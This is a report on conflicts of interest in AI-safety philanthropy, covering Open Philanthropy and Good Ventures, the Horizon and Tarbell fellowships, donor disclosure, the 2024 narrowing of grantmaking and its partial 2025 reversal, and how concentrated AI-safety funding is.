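Before Horizon, Zwetsloot ran a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. He noticed that engineers who wanted to work on policy had few ways to do so. Because he had no legal entity and had never run a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis. It provided nearly $3 million for the 2022 class.

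Horizon does not appear to have linked any of its later changes to the criticism.

| Change | Date | Relative to the October 2023 story | Reason Horizon gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became a separate nonprofit | Formed in 2022, operating from 2023 | Before | It had always planned to |
| Dropped wording about catastrophic risks from its selection page | Between August 2022 and October 2023 | Before | None known |
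| Policy of refusing donors who want specific policy outcomes | In force by November 2023 | Unclear | Independence from donors |
| Refusal of corporate and government money | In force by June 2026 | Unclear | Independence |
| Search for more funders | Under way by November 2023 | Unclear | Long-term survival |

In November 2023, a month after the story, Zwetsloot said the programme had always been meant to separate from Open Philanthropy. He had an obvious reason to say so then, but the dates support his account. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of the organisation's tax returns, lists 2022 as the year it was formed. Its board then had three voting members: Zwetsloot, his co-founder Joan Gass, and Helen Toner, who was also a director of OpenAI at the time. Horizon was legally separate from its funder, but Toner helped to govern a company that its fellows' work could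 affect.

The wording of the selection criteria is more awkward for Horizon. In an August 2022 version of a document about the fellowship, Open Philanthropy said the candidates it would consider included people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". The same document said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, Horizon's page no longer had the sentence about catastrophic risks. Both organisations said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI.

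These statements can all be true, because a program can welcome people who share an interest without requiring it. But an applicant who read the 2022 document would have known what the funder cared about. Outsiders cannot tell whether removing the sentence changed whom Horizon chose. In the 2027 announcement, Horizon asks for knowledge of a technology and doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to a Washington Examiner article critical of the programme, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Others had gone to the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Party balance is weak evidence of the fellows' views on AI risk, but the Examiner also found that some fellows had published essays attacking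 apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation.

Horizon turns down donors who appear to want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. This rule would not exclude a donor who only wants Washington to take catastrophic risks more seriously, because that is not a specific outcome, yet it is the aim critics attributed to Open Philanthropy. fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) reports second-hand that Horizon also bans corporate money, but that ban would not stop a gift from someone who owns a large part of an AI company.

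None of these changes limits what fellows work on, which was Stretton's concern. Some placements in 2023 would have satisfied him. One fellow helped run the health department's free COVID test and mask programme, and another worked at the Senate Commerce Committee, mostly on the law that subsidises chip factories. But Horizon lets the fellow and the host choose, and other placements were much closer to its funders' interests.

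The Examiner's examples concern export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon wrote in a profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee that she had worked on "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Anthropic buys many chips, so it could benefit from such a law. By then, a nonprofit held Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in the company. There is no evidence that a donor asked for any of this work, and many people with no connection to Horizon favour export controls. Under Stretton's standard, though, a fellow should not work on a subject in which the funder has a policy interest,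 even if the fellow's views are sincere.

Horizon says the host directs the fellow's work. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides. This supervision protects an office from a fellow with an open agenda, but less well from a slant that nobody notices, because offices take these fellows when they have no one else who knows the subject.

Recusal would be a workable compromise. Fellows could stay out of bills that would directly affect a company in which a major donor has a stake, and still help with everything else. The rule would hardly affect a fellow working on biotechnology, but it would be much more limiting for an AI fellow whose senator is drafting a licensing bill, and the senator might decide the fellow was no longer worth having.

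Horizon's fellowship programme has grown. Politico counted more than a dozen fellows in 2023, and by July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni. It now recruits senior fellows to lead projects and advise senior officials, and it runs a faster scheme that places experienced people in the executive branch. More than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The funder no longer pays their salaries at that point, but its choice of who got a start in Washington continues to affect who works in policy there long afterwards.

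### Tracing Horizon's money

Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. The 2022 figure can be calculated from tax filings.

American charities publish their tax returns but can withhold their donors' names, which are blanked out in Horizon's 2022 return. To count as a public charity, a nonprofit has to show that it has broad support, and the form counts a large private donor's gifts only up to 2% of the total. Horizon received $11,937,990 in 2022 and reported that $11,599,230 of it was above that limit. If one donor gave all of the excess, that donor's gifts came to $11,837,990, which is the excess plus the $238,760 allowed under the 2% limit.

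Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles grants from the funders' own returns, lists a grant of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and another of $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which accounts for the remainder. Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, but Horizon already had $11.8 million in cash at the end of 2022. In its first year as a separate organisation, Horizon therefore seems to have received all its money from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy's affiliate.

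That exercise works because Good Ventures is a private foundation and has to list its grants. It fails for 2024, when Horizon's revenue was $13.1 million. Grantable's two largest entries for that year are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both sponsor donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show whose accounts the money came from. Together they gave about 83% of Horizon's revenue. The exact share is uncertain because the sponsors' accounting years may differ from Horizon's.

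The listed purposes of the two gifts don't reveal the original donor. The National Philanthropic Trust listed "health", and Vanguard listed the recipient's exempt purpose. The donor could be an Anthropic employee, someone who dislikes AI regulation, or Moskovitz and Tuna, who keep some of their charitable money in donor-advised funds. Using such a fund is common and doesn't suggest that anyone was hiding. But outsiders could trace Horizon's money more easily before the criticism than after it.

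The Examiner also reported that a third sponsor, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave Horizon millions of dollars. Grantable lists the gift as $6.5 million in 2022. That cannot be right as it stands, because the other two grants account for all of Horizon's contributions that year, and its total revenue in 2023 was $4.4 million.

In 2025 Horizon told the Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. Grantable lists four foundations and charities among Horizon's 2024 donors, including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, but together they gave about $320,000, less than 3% of that year's revenue. The Maurice Amado Foundation, one of two additional supporters that The Chronicle of Philanthropy named in 2023, gave $10,000 that year. An organisation can therefore have many donors and still depend on one or two of them.

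By Skaggs's standard, Horizon does well at disclosing who its fellows are and where they work. Politico used the biographies and placements Horizon publishes to find that Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI. Horizon's disclosure of its donors has become weaker. It could fix this by publishing what each large donor gave, including those who gave through a fund, or by declining large gifts from people who won't be named.

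### TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships

When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesman pointed to similar programmes run by TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. The comparison shows that Horizon did not invent the arrangement, but it doesn't rule out conflicts of interest.

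In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Congress. This funding breaches Stretton's standard more clearly than Horizon's does. A law on AI would directly regulate several of the companies paying, whereas Open Philanthropy was connected to Anthropic through its main donor's investment and its staff's relationships. Skaggs's standard is easier to meet when companies give under their own names, since a senator's office can see why Google might care about an AI bill.

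TechCongress fellows also work on technology policy, so Stretton would presumably object to any TechCongress funder with a policy interest in technology. To meet Skaggs's standard, an office that hosts a fellow would need to know both that TechCongress pays the fellow and who funds TechCongress.

All three programmes exist because Congress employs few technical experts. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices would ideally have permanent experts on staff, partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them, and that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. Public salaries would satisfy both standards. Until Congress pays for more experts, offices that refuse fellows because of their funding may end up relying on company lobbyists, whose interests are larger, though easier to see.

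### Tarbell and the AI beat

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism began in 2022 and pays early-career reporters to cover AI in newsrooms. Its fellows have worked at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and the Verge. For the class that started in September 2025, it offered up to $50,000 for nine months, with ten weeks of training beforehand. As at Horizon, the nonprofit pays the fellows and the host supervises them, in this case through its editors.

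The main objections came in late 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed out that Open Philanthropy was Tarbell's largest donor and that the programme had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. It also noted that NBC News had announced major layoffs a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it did not pay.

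The review is weak evidence of donor influence because it had no comparison group. AI reporters with no connection to Tarbell also write about safety and regulation. Many of the stories the Examiner listed were about deepfakes, biased models, chatbots and eating disorders, or the energy that data centres use. In 2023, critics of Open Philanthropy said its money was pushing problems like these off the agenda. The Examiner's point about the layoffs was stronger, since a subsidised reporter can allow a newsroom to keep covering one beat while it cuts others.

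An NBC News story by a Tarbell fellow raised a more concrete problem. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, and that they described the subpoenas as intimidation. One of the organisations involved, the Future of Life Institute, had given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million. The Washington Examiner noted that NBC told readers the institute partly funds Tarbell, which pays the fellow's salary.

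The subpoenas were newsworthy, and the donation does not make the report wrong. But one of Tarbell's donors was a party to the dispute the fellow was covering, which Stretton's standard would have ruled out. A newsroom the size of NBC's could easily have assigned another reporter. NBC did meet Skaggs's standard in this case, because its note named both Tarbell and the donor with a stake in the story.

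Tarbell also discloses such ties in its own publication, Transformer. The article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* disclosed that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's main funder and that one of the people quoted had donated to Tarbell. When the editors realised they had left out another donor that the article mentioned, they added a note in its next update. Host newsrooms could require such disclosures in every story a fellow writes about a Tarbell donor.

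Tarbell's main safeguard is editorial independence. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told the Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy, and Tarbell says neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. It also says it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That is hard to reconcile with its call for 2025 applicants, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which described the ideal candidates as people who "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". The call also presented journalism as a neglected career for people who want to reduce those risks.

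Tarbell's stated preference for applicants who worry about the subject they would cover is a form of selection by viewpoint. Many good reporters have such worries, and a health correspondent who worries about cancer isn't biased. But the preference resembles the sentence that disappeared from Horizon's page, and Tarbell was still using it to recruit its 2025 class, well after the Politico story.

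Tarbell's donor rules are stricter than Horizon's. It refuses contributions from companies that develop or deploy frontier AI (the most advanced models) and, for now, personal donations from their employees. These rules were in force by March 2026, but it is unclear whether they predate the objections of late 2025. *Tarbell*, an older fundraising page, also ruled out anonymous donations above $10,000, which would have excluded an unidentified gift like those in Horizon's 2024 accounts. Tarbell names its donors, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 11, most with the years they gave.

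The ban on employees' money does not cover the people critics have complained about most. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were among Anthropic's earliest investors but don't work there, and Tarbell takes money from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which direct much of the two men's giving. An Anthropic engineer with a modest number of shares, however, cannot donate. The rule does keep Tarbell from depending on people whose employer its fellows investigate, which matters more each year as those employees grow richer.

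OpenAI also funds journalism. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) listed a fellowship programme with the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which has given grants, engineering help and AI credits to newspapers including the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Seattle Times. Axios itself took OpenAI's money in 2025 to expand its local news service to more cities. These programmes mostly help newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell pays reporters to write about it, so OpenAI has less direct influence over what readers learn about AI companies. But a newspaper that relies on OpenAI for money and software also has to decide how hard to investigate the company, and Tarbell's rules would have required it to refuse the money.

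## Good Ventures narrows what it will fund

Horizon and Tarbell could rewrite their own rules, but they had no say over what else Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of their money, supported. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some kinds of work and would not take on new ones. It gave reasons other than the criticism, and some of the areas it left, such as wild animal welfare, have no connection to AI companies. The announcement can still look like a response to the critics because it came eight months after Politico's investigation.

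### The June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures wrote that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Farmed shrimp, for example, is a sub-cause within the focus area of farm animal welfare. The foundation generally planned to give more in its existing fields and was not closing any whole programme. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term.

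Good Ventures blamed its own rapid growth. Over the previous couple of years it had added many focus areas and strategies as it worked towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, fast enough to use up the fortune eventually. Each addition took leaders' time and energy that it had not planned for. It now wanted a smaller number of strategies that its leaders believed in more strongly. It apologised to the grantees it was dropping and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It did not mention conflicts of interest or AI companies.

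Good Ventures made the decision without deferring to Open Philanthropy. Berger (2024), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June in *An update from Good Ventures*. He warned that his staff would now set a higher bar for grants that might take up the couple's limited attention.

Before this change, Good Ventures had almost never turned down a recommendation from Open Philanthropy, according to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Afterwards, Open Philanthropy's staff had to consider both whether a grant would do good and whether the donors would want to be associated with it. Habryka predicted that, if asked, many staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial" but thought it was a matter of judgement whether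 the change was "huge".

At the couple's 2025 rate of giving, 5% is about $30 million a year. The cut was small for Good Ventures, but it could be very large for a field with few other donors. A charity that got most of its budget from Good Ventures would lose that money.

### Which areas lost support

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, a forum post from a few months later. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who lost funding or from comments on the forum.

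| Area | What changed | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Good Ventures declined to start funding it | Berger, in his post |
| Wild animal welfare | Good Ventures withdrew | Wild Animal Initiative, a grantee, and forum comments |
| Invertebrate welfare, including farmed shrimp | Good Ventures withdrew | Forum comments only |
| Projects of the rationalist community | Good Ventures withdrew, at least from Lightcone | Habryka, in forum comments |
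| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, in a forum comment |
| Macrostrategy and futurism | Good Ventures limited what it would consider | Implied by a comment Berger posted in 2025 |
| Gene editing | Unclear | One forum comment, whose writer was unsure how far it went |

Digital minds research is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Macrostrategy is the study of what could shape humanity's long-term future. Members of the rationalist community, many of them on LessWrong, try to reason explicitly and follow arguments even to unpopular conclusions.

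It is also unclear whether the limit on right-of-centre work was part of the June decision. In November 2024 Muehlhauser said only that Good Ventures had told his team about it "some time ago".

Without a list, other donors could not easily see where their money was needed. Wild Animal Initiative made its loss of funding public, and The Navigation Fund agreed to fill the gap through 2026. Organisations that kept quiet, perhaps hoping that Good Ventures would fund them again, had less chance of finding a new funder.

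### Moskovitz's explanation

Moskovitz answered critics at length in the comments under Berger's post. He later deleted his account, so his comments now appear anonymous. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, the notes to a podcast interview with Habryka, Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton (2025) warned that some anonymous comments in the thread are by other people. Many of Moskovitz's comments can still be identified because people replied to him by name or because he wrote in the first person about Good Ventures' decisions.

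He said he generally believed the dropped areas were valuable, at least in expectation. Habryka had guessed that the couple were avoiding work that could damage their reputation or was "weird" enough to harm them in other ways. Moskovitz at first called this basically right and added that such work also harmed effective altruism as a whole. Digital minds research, for example, could lead people to assume that everyone worried about AI was afraid of conscious machines like the Terminator. He later took this statement back because readers thought he was talking only about public relations.

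He considered "PR risk" too narrow a description. Funding also used up energy, attention and political influence and caused stress, and these limited him more than money did. In that election year he was anxious about retribution for the couple's work in national politics, but he put up with the anxiety because he believed in the work. After long thought, though, he still wasn't convinced that insect welfare was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, so he wanted a donor who felt strongly about it to take over. He had cut the areas where he had the least conviction and saw the most potential for trouble.

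One commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large lump sum to an independent grantmaker, so that it could truthfully say it did not control the later grants. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him it was naive to think critics would accept it. As an example, he said many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 Good Ventures had funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. He said a public statement explaining this had helped only a little.

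His experience also suggests why Open Philanthropy's first reply to Politico persuaded so few critics. Its spokesman had stressed that Horizon chose and placed the fellows on its own. By Moskovitz's account, outsiders hold the original donor responsible for what its money leads to, no matter who made the decisions.

Moskovitz accepted some of that responsibility. He wrote that he could not know all the grantees but could not escape responsibility for them, "reputationally or otherwise". He had first tried to reject individual grants, but he couldn't predict which ones he would later regret, so he cut whole categories. He also wrote that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. He hoped more donors would help make and defend the decisions as well as fund the grants.

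Readers of these comments still disagreed about Moskovitz's main reason. One commenter thought he wanted to do fewer things well and stand behind everything he paid for, and Moskovitz said this was part of it. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, another post about the podcast, thought Moskovitz had cut off the rationalists mainly because he found some of their views immoral, but admitted knowing little of the background. Moskovitz's own words partly support this view. He wrote that he did not want to wake up to find he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

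### Reputational cost is not a conflict of interest

A reputational cost is the trust, goodwill or influence that a funder loses because of something it paid for. It often has nothing to do with a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy once helped effective altruists buy Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue. Many people thought the purchase was inconsistent with the movement's values, and Berger came to regret the grant. They objected to how the money was spent, and would have done so even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had a private interest.

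A conflict of interest can also exist without harming the funder's reputation, if nobody has noticed it. The harm comes when outsiders see a conflict, or think they do, and trust the funder less.

A funder trying to protect its reputation would drop different grants from one trying to remove a conflict of interest. For example, a grant to a respected group that tests Anthropic's models would have involved a conflict in June 2024, because Moskovitz still owned shares in Anthropic. A grant to study whether insects feel pain would not have, but it would have attracted more ridicule, and Good Ventures stopped making grants of that kind.

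One commenter noticed that most of the bad press over the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures would continue to fund, particularly catastrophic risk from AI. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would remain, but said he belonged to the "less is less" school of PR, meaning that supporting fewer things would bring less of it.

The narrowing did little to answer the five charges. It did not affect Moskovitz's shares or Open Philanthropy's personal ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz said AI safety deserved more of the couple's attention, so they were not moving away from the work a shareholder might profit from. The narrowing also gave him more control over individual decisions while he owned the shares, which made his conflict more serious by the National Academies' criteria.

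The narrowing had a mixed effect on the funder's policy agenda. Critics in 2023 complained that Open Philanthropy was pushing lawmakers towards speculative long-term risks, and digital minds and macrostrategy were among the most speculative subjects it had considered. But its fellows and grantees were not discussing either subject with Congress, and their policy work continued.

Moskovitz said he was not detailing specific decisions because critics, including effective altruists, used any extra information to attack him. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. This is understandable from someone who had spent hours answering strangers and felt misunderstood, but it made the charge of covert influence harder for the foundation to answer.

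The decision also showed how much grantees depended on one couple. A project that Open Philanthropy's experts thought was excellent could lose its funding because the couple no longer wanted to be associated with it. Berger called the reliance on one funder a structural risk and brought forward plans to work with other donors.

### Habryka's criticism

Habryka claimed on Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton's podcast in April 2025 that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said it was no longer enough for a good project to pose little reputational risk; the low risk had to be obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

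If a grantmaker finds a promising project that might attract a hostile article, Moskovitz might accept the risk after discussing it with her. But if she rarely gets to talk to him, she will tend to recommend only projects that need no explanation, and applicants who learn this will avoid anything controversial. As a result, more work is lost than the donors rejected. In the 2024 thread, Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that Moskovitz's decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

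The Politico story appeared during the period Habryka named, but he did not say that it caused the change. Another likely influence was the collapse of FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, and Moskovitz complained that outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

Habryka was not a neutral witness, because his organisation had lost Good Ventures' support. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he also wrote that he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad. The hosts said the episode was one-sided and that nobody involved was happy about that. Open Philanthropy had declined their invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which they read out at the end.

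A commenter on the same post objected that Habryka had oversimplified, because Moskovitz had repeatedly said reputation was only part of his reasoning. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had been frustrated by particular misreadings but had confirmed the broad outline. Both are partly right. Moskovitz did name other concerns, but several, including the stress of defending grants and the loss of political influence, arise because people object to what he funds.

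### Whether the policy steered groups away from the right

In 2024, Habryka also accused Open Philanthropy of refusing to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party and said he did not think conflicts of interest were the cause. He feared that AI policy groups would avoid Republicans to protect their funding, which would make AI safety a partisan issue.

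Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, responded on 14 November to what he called misconceptions about his team's grants. When a reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures' limits, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might change, and were far from what Habryka had described. His team also regularly recommended such work to other donors, and he estimated that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for it. He thought the problem was a shortage of good projects, as his team had found only a few in years of searching.

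Habryka doubted that other donors could make up for Good Ventures, which he thought still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Habryka then offered to bet that the share was above 90% across the organisation, but accepted that it might be much lower in AI policy.

The most obvious counterexample to Habryka's accusation is the Horizon fellowship, which places fellows in both parties' offices. When someone raised this, Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did fund bipartisan groups, but that Horizon might lose its funding if it became publicly associated with the right. That prediction is untested. Another reader, commenting on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, found that Open Philanthropy had supported Civita, a Norwegian think tank, to build conservative support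 for foreign aid. Habryka replied that he had meant American politics.

These examples show that "even slightly" was an exaggeration. But conservative American groups lobbying on AI may still have had less chance of getting Good Ventures' money than progressive ones, and Muehlhauser's statement suggests that some did. This matters for the conflict-of-interest debate because some of the funders' harshest critics were on the right, and the limit gave them a reason to think the money served a political side, even if none of it served Anthropic's shareholders.

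People also disagreed about whether grantees felt free to criticise AI companies. Some doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often criticised the leading companies, so Muehlhauser posted examples that a colleague had collected. He called the list a convenience sample, and he had to remove two journalists from it because Open Philanthropy had not funded their publication. The remaining examples are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy's money bought silence about the companies, but they don't show how many other people kept quiet. Habryka guessed that criticising Moskovitz himself put a grant at more risk than criticising Open Philanthropy did.

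### The partial reversal in October 2025

On 1 October 2025, more than fifteen months after the announcement, Berger commented under his original post that Good Ventures was now open to supporting digital minds research that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of work in right-of-centre AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy. He did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationalist community.

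The change suggests that, as Moskovitz had said, the earlier limits depended on what the couple were willing to take on at the time. He had called digital minds research inexpensive and worth funding, and had wanted another donor to take it on. By May 2025 other donors had done so. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced a joint programme of fellowships and grants from Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, so Good Ventures would no longer be the only large funder defending the subject in public.

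The subject had also become more respectable. zdgroff pointed out that 22 of the 123 pages in Anthropic's model card for Claude 4, the document describing the model and its tests, concerned whether the model might deserve moral consideration. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year in the field, Anthropic also planned to take on research fellows to work on the welfare of its models.

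Berger did not give a reason for reopening right-of-centre policy work. Republicans had controlled the White House and both houses of Congress since January 2025, so a funder that wanted to influence American AI policy had a practical reason to support groups that Republicans would listen to. If that was the motive, the 2024 limit had begun to reduce the funder's political influence, one of the resources Moskovitz had wanted to save.

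Berger did not think the change was huge, because Open Philanthropy was already directing more money from other donors. But applicants still had to guess what Good Ventures would accept, since it was judging grants in several of the reopened areas case by case.

The cuts and the reversal had little to do with the couple's stake in Anthropic, which they had already given to a nonprofit. Digital minds research could still involve a small conflict of interest. If researchers concluded that models like Claude have interests that deserve protection, Anthropic might have to change how it trains and sells them, and the nonprofit's shares could lose value. Good Ventures declined to fund this research in 2024 and took it up in 2025, and it did not publicly mention the conflict in either year.

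## Open Philanthropy seeks more donors and becomes Coefficient Giving

From 2024 Open Philanthropy worked seriously on finding more donors, and in November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving to reflect this. Dependence on one funder is a different problem from a financial interest. The grantees that Good Ventures dropped in 2024 would have lost that money even if Moskovitz and Tuna had never invested in Anthropic. Donating the Anthropic shares did not help grantees that had no other donor, and finding more donors would not have changed who owned the shares.

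### What more donors can fix

An evaluator that gets $8 million of its $10 million budget from one foundation would close if it published something the foundation hated and lost the grant. If five donors each gave $2 million instead, losing one would mean a bad year and some layoffs, but the evaluator could publish and stay open.

Having several donors protects an evaluator only if they don't all leave at once. Five donors who share a worldview may all object to the same report. If they all own Anthropic shares, they all stand to lose money when the evaluator finds something wrong with Claude. And if they all take advice from the same person, the evaluator effectively has one funder.

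The AI Safety Fund, which pays for research on the most advanced models, shows how a long list of backers can mislead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the forum's four founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among the backers. The others included three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 investment round. The forum, an industry body, took over management of the fund from an outside institute, which had announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

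### How concentrated the money is

Sources give two totals for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety, about $336 million and more than $580 million, which probably cover different periods. The lower total appears to stop at the end of 2023 and is consistent with the more than $330 million that Semafor reported that October. The higher one appeared in November 2025 in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), an Associated Press interview.

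Both figures are now far too low. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from after August 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that Coefficient Giving had committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Adding the 2024 and 2025 commitments to the $336 million gives about $855 million by the end of 2025. The $580 million figure must stop earlier or leave out some kinds of grant, since otherwise only $61 million would remain for everything before 2024.

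These figures are commitments, so a grant spread over several years probably counts in full when Coefficient Giving approves it. This makes the totals uneven. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

It is harder to say what share of the field this represents, because Open Philanthropy published two inconsistent estimates of the field's total funding for 2024. In a footnote to its *Request for proposals* on AI governance, it guessed that philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks from AI came to less than $200 million a year. A year later it estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money if the first estimate is right, but at most 37% if the second is. The second may include work that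 the first left out, but it is hard to find enough other donors in 2024 to reach $450 million.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, has the best breakdown by funder. Its figures are often best guesses from public information, and some money appears in more than one row.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
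| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Not given; it also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others |
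| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | about $20 million | about $20 million | Various |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and would supply about 56% in 2026. If it had stopped giving in 2025, the others would have had to give 3.6 times as much to fill the gap, compared with a little more than twice as much in 2026. Most of this progress depends on two forecasts. The bulletin calculated Longview's $350 million by doubling the growth in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation had not made any AI safety grants before 2026.

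The situation is worse for anyone worried about funders' shares in AI companies. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Tallinn's fund and Lightcone Commons all draw on people or bodies with a past or present stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. They account for about 73% of the money expected in 2026, compared with 79% in 2025, and some of Longview's donors may own such shares too. The rivalry between the two companies helps a little, because a grantee with money from both sides could criticise either company and keep the other's backers. But a law that slowed the whole industry could hurt both sets of backers financially, so a grantee that campaigned for such a law would have less protection.

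The funders differ more in their views than in their assets. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, so a group that wants hard limits on the companies can apply to him as well as to Coefficient Giving. Schmidt Sciences also pays for work that makes AI more capable, which few of the others would do. The sums involved are small compared with $1 billion, though.

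The field had tried to spread its funding before. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a 2023 post, counted four new grantmakers that together were committing $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year across several causes. Its author could not tell how much of this was new money. For instance, Tallinn, already a large donor, was partly funding one of the four.

### The October 2025 appeal

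In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published on 2 October, Open Philanthropy asked other donors for help. It conceded that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and that other donors could correct their blind spots. For example, it had been slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small multi-donor fund started by a former BlackRock portfolio manager, had already been paying for some of that work. The post discussed blind spots in judgement but did not mention Anthropic shares or relationships with the companies.

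It gave three other reasons. Some good projects fell outside what Good Ventures would support, including some conservative groups working on AI policy. The field as a whole had too little money. And groups that try to influence policy need particular donors, because where their money comes from affects who will listen to them. For example, a right-of-centre group does better with donors from the right, and a group working on European policy with European donors.

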